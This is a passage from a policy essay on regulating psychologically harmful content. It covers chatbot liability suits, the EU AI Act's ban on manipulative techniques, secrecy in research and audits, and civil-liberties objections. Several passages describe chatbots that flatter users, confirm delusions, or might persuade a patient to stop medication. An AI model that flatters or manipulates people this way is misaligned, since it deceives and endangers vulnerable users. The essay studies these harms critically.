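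These are allegations, and no court appears to have decided after a trial that a chatbot caused a user's death or delusion. Causation will be hard to prove in individual cases, for the same reasons doctors find it hard. Some plaintiffs may also lack the kind of injury the law requires. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes a gambling case in which a federal court held that New York product liability law requires physical injury. A person who lost a job and a marriage to a delusion but wasn't physically hurt might not meet that requirement.

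Liability can also restrict speech without any statute. FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) argues that the threat of a civil suit endangers free expression, as regulation does. A cautious company may remove far more than a court would require. In November 2025, for instance, Character.AI barred under-18s from open-ended chats.

### The European ban on manipulative techniques

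The EU's AI Act bans certain techniques rather than particular content. Article 5(1)(a) applies to AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with "the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour (Covington, *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, 2025). The distortion must impair people's ability to make an informed decision and cause, or be reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, and the maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

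Two days later the European Commission adopted guidelines on how it interprets the ban. Their examples of subliminal techniques include hidden images and sounds too faint to notice, according to Privacy World's *The European Commission's Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025). The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Prohibited AI practices* notes that the guidelines aren't binding, and that EU law already prohibits subliminal techniques in audiovisual advertising without requiring proof of significant harm.

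Commentators disagree about whether the EU AI Act's ban on manipulative techniques requires intent. Privacy World reads the guidelines as requiring the provider or deployer to intend significant harm when a technique is manipulative. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says the ban applies even if nobody intended to manipulate. Recital 29 of the Act settles part of this by stating that an intention to cause significant harm isn't necessary. But the article itself uses the word "purposefully", and a court may have to decide how that applies to a chatbot that learned to flatter from users' ratings.

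The conditions make the ban narrower than its reputation suggests. A perturbed picture that made voters slightly more likely to call a politician trustworthy might count as subliminal, but someone would still have to show that it distorted decisions and did significant harm. A strobing video that caused seizures would probably fall outside the ban because the harm doesn't come from distorting a decision. The ban is much more likely to cover a chatbot that persuaded a patient to stop taking medication, but an investigator would need evidence of a manipulative technique, not just one piece of bad advice.

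Section 183 of Britain's Online Safety Act also restricts a technique, but the offence depends on the sender's intent, so the same flashing image stays legal in a laboratory or a warning video.

### Banning content and withholding research

A ban needs more evidence than any other restriction because it removes the material for everyone, including the people it would help. LessWrong had almost no evidence for its ban on Roko's basilisk. Governments would have a better case for restricting detailed descriptions of suicide methods, but even there, leaving those details out of a story achieves most of what banning the story could.

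Withholding research is stricter still in one respect, because it keeps people from learning that a hazard exists. Research on flashing images is a good argument against withholding. A malicious person could use the published thresholds to work out roughly which images are dangerous, but nobody could build a checker without them. Researchers can often publish the measurements and withhold the finished stimulus, much as TV Tokyo withheld the Pokémon footage.

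Restricting publication might be easier to justify if researchers discovered an image that injured ordinary viewers and had no known defence. They could then reasonably delay publishing instructions for making it while they warned device makers, as security researchers do with software flaws. They would still need to let independent experts check the finding so that outsiders could tell a real hazard from an excuse for secrecy.

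California's new audits raise this problem in a milder form. The audit reports that operators give to the attorney general stay confidential, and the public will get only an annual summary, starting in 2028. Some secrecy may protect children's data and trade secrets, but families and researchers will have little way to judge whether a particular chatbot passed for good reasons.

### Civil-liberties objections

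Critics object that "psychological harm" is too vague a basis for a legal rule, since a sad novel, a harsh review and a breakup can all cause distress. California responds by covering only severe and reasonably foreseeable psychological or emotional harm to "a reasonable child". This makes the definition more predictable, but it fits the problem badly because the children most at risk may react in ways that a typical child would not. A rule that specifies the product's behaviour, such as limits on flashing, does not require predicting each person's reaction. Such a rule is harder to write for chatbots because even clinicians often disagree about whether a reply was appropriate.

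Over-removal is a more practical worry. The Business Council of New York State's *S.9051 (Gonzalez) / A.10379A (Bores)*, written about an earlier version of the New York bill, argues that overbroad definitions would cover educational and research tools and effectively ban minors from using them. The final law exempts research and technical assistance only if the chatbot can't respond on other topics, so most general chatbots don't qualify. Common Sense Media's *Prohibition on Unsafe Chatbot Features for Minors* (2026) replies that the law targets features that simulate companionship. That describes its purpose fairly, but the text also prohibits "personal opinions", and a $25,000 penalty gives companies a strong reason to read it broadly. Regulators could weaken that incentive by penalising a pattern of prohibited replies found in testing instead of a single reply.

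Another objection is that restrictions can be paternalistic. Most people with a mental illness can make their own decisions most of the time, and a rule that limited what they could read or discuss because of a diagnosis would treat them as permanently incapable. A company would also have to know the diagnosis to apply the rule. Defenders of restrictions answer that psychosis can take away the judgement that consent requires. This is true during an episode, but it supports temporary measures for someone who shows signs of illness, and limits that patients choose in advance, rather than a general rule for everyone with a diagnosis.

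Courts can restrict a person's access to a chatbot when there is specific evidence of danger to someone else. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* describes a temporary April 2026 order that kept a man's account locked after his former girlfriend said he would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. The order had an expiry date and a judge had reviewed it, safeguards that a company's automatic block usually lacks.

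Restrictions may also take away useful support. In the Danish records, chatbots seemed to help almost as many patients as they might have harmed. A lonely person who talks to a chatbot at night may have no one else to talk to. This is a strong objection to barring people from using chatbots, but a weaker one to changing how chatbots answer. A chatbot can keep talking with someone and take his fear seriously without confirming that his neighbours are spying on him.

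### Three examples

The four conditions give different results for a strobing video, a disturbing philosophical argument and a flattering chatbot.

| Condition | Strobing video | Disturbing argument | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious harm | Seizures | Distress, with very thin evidence | Worsened delusions |
| Causal link | Well established | One second-hand report for the basilisk | Fairly good for worsening an illness, weak for causing one |
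| Predictable rule | Flash rate, contrast and area | None that would spare ordinary philosophy | Only for clear or repeated behaviour |
| Milder means than a ban | Slow or dim the flashes | Publish the rebuttal | Retrain the model and offer settings |

A legal limit on flashing video is easy to justify for broadcasters, who can check a programme before showing it. For online uploads, a platform could dim the risky passage by default and let viewers restore it, which would protect people who don't know they are photosensitive. Deleting the video would rarely be necessary. A criminal penalty makes sense only for someone who sends the flashes to hurt people.

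The argument should stay legal and available. A forum moderator may still move it behind a link, ask its author to tone down the threats, or remove it from a support group for people with obsessive thoughts. These decisions apply only to that forum, and members can read the argument elsewhere. If someone repeatedly sent it to a person he knew was terrified by it, that could legally count as harassment, whatever the argument's merits.

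Chatbots are the hardest case. The evidence justifies requiring developers to test for sycophancy in long conversations, correct serious failures and let outsiders check the results. It also supports limits that adults can set for themselves, but not bans on warmth, praise or particular subjects. A rule against particular words would also block harmless fiction, so developers should instead have to make chatbots take account of what the user has already said.
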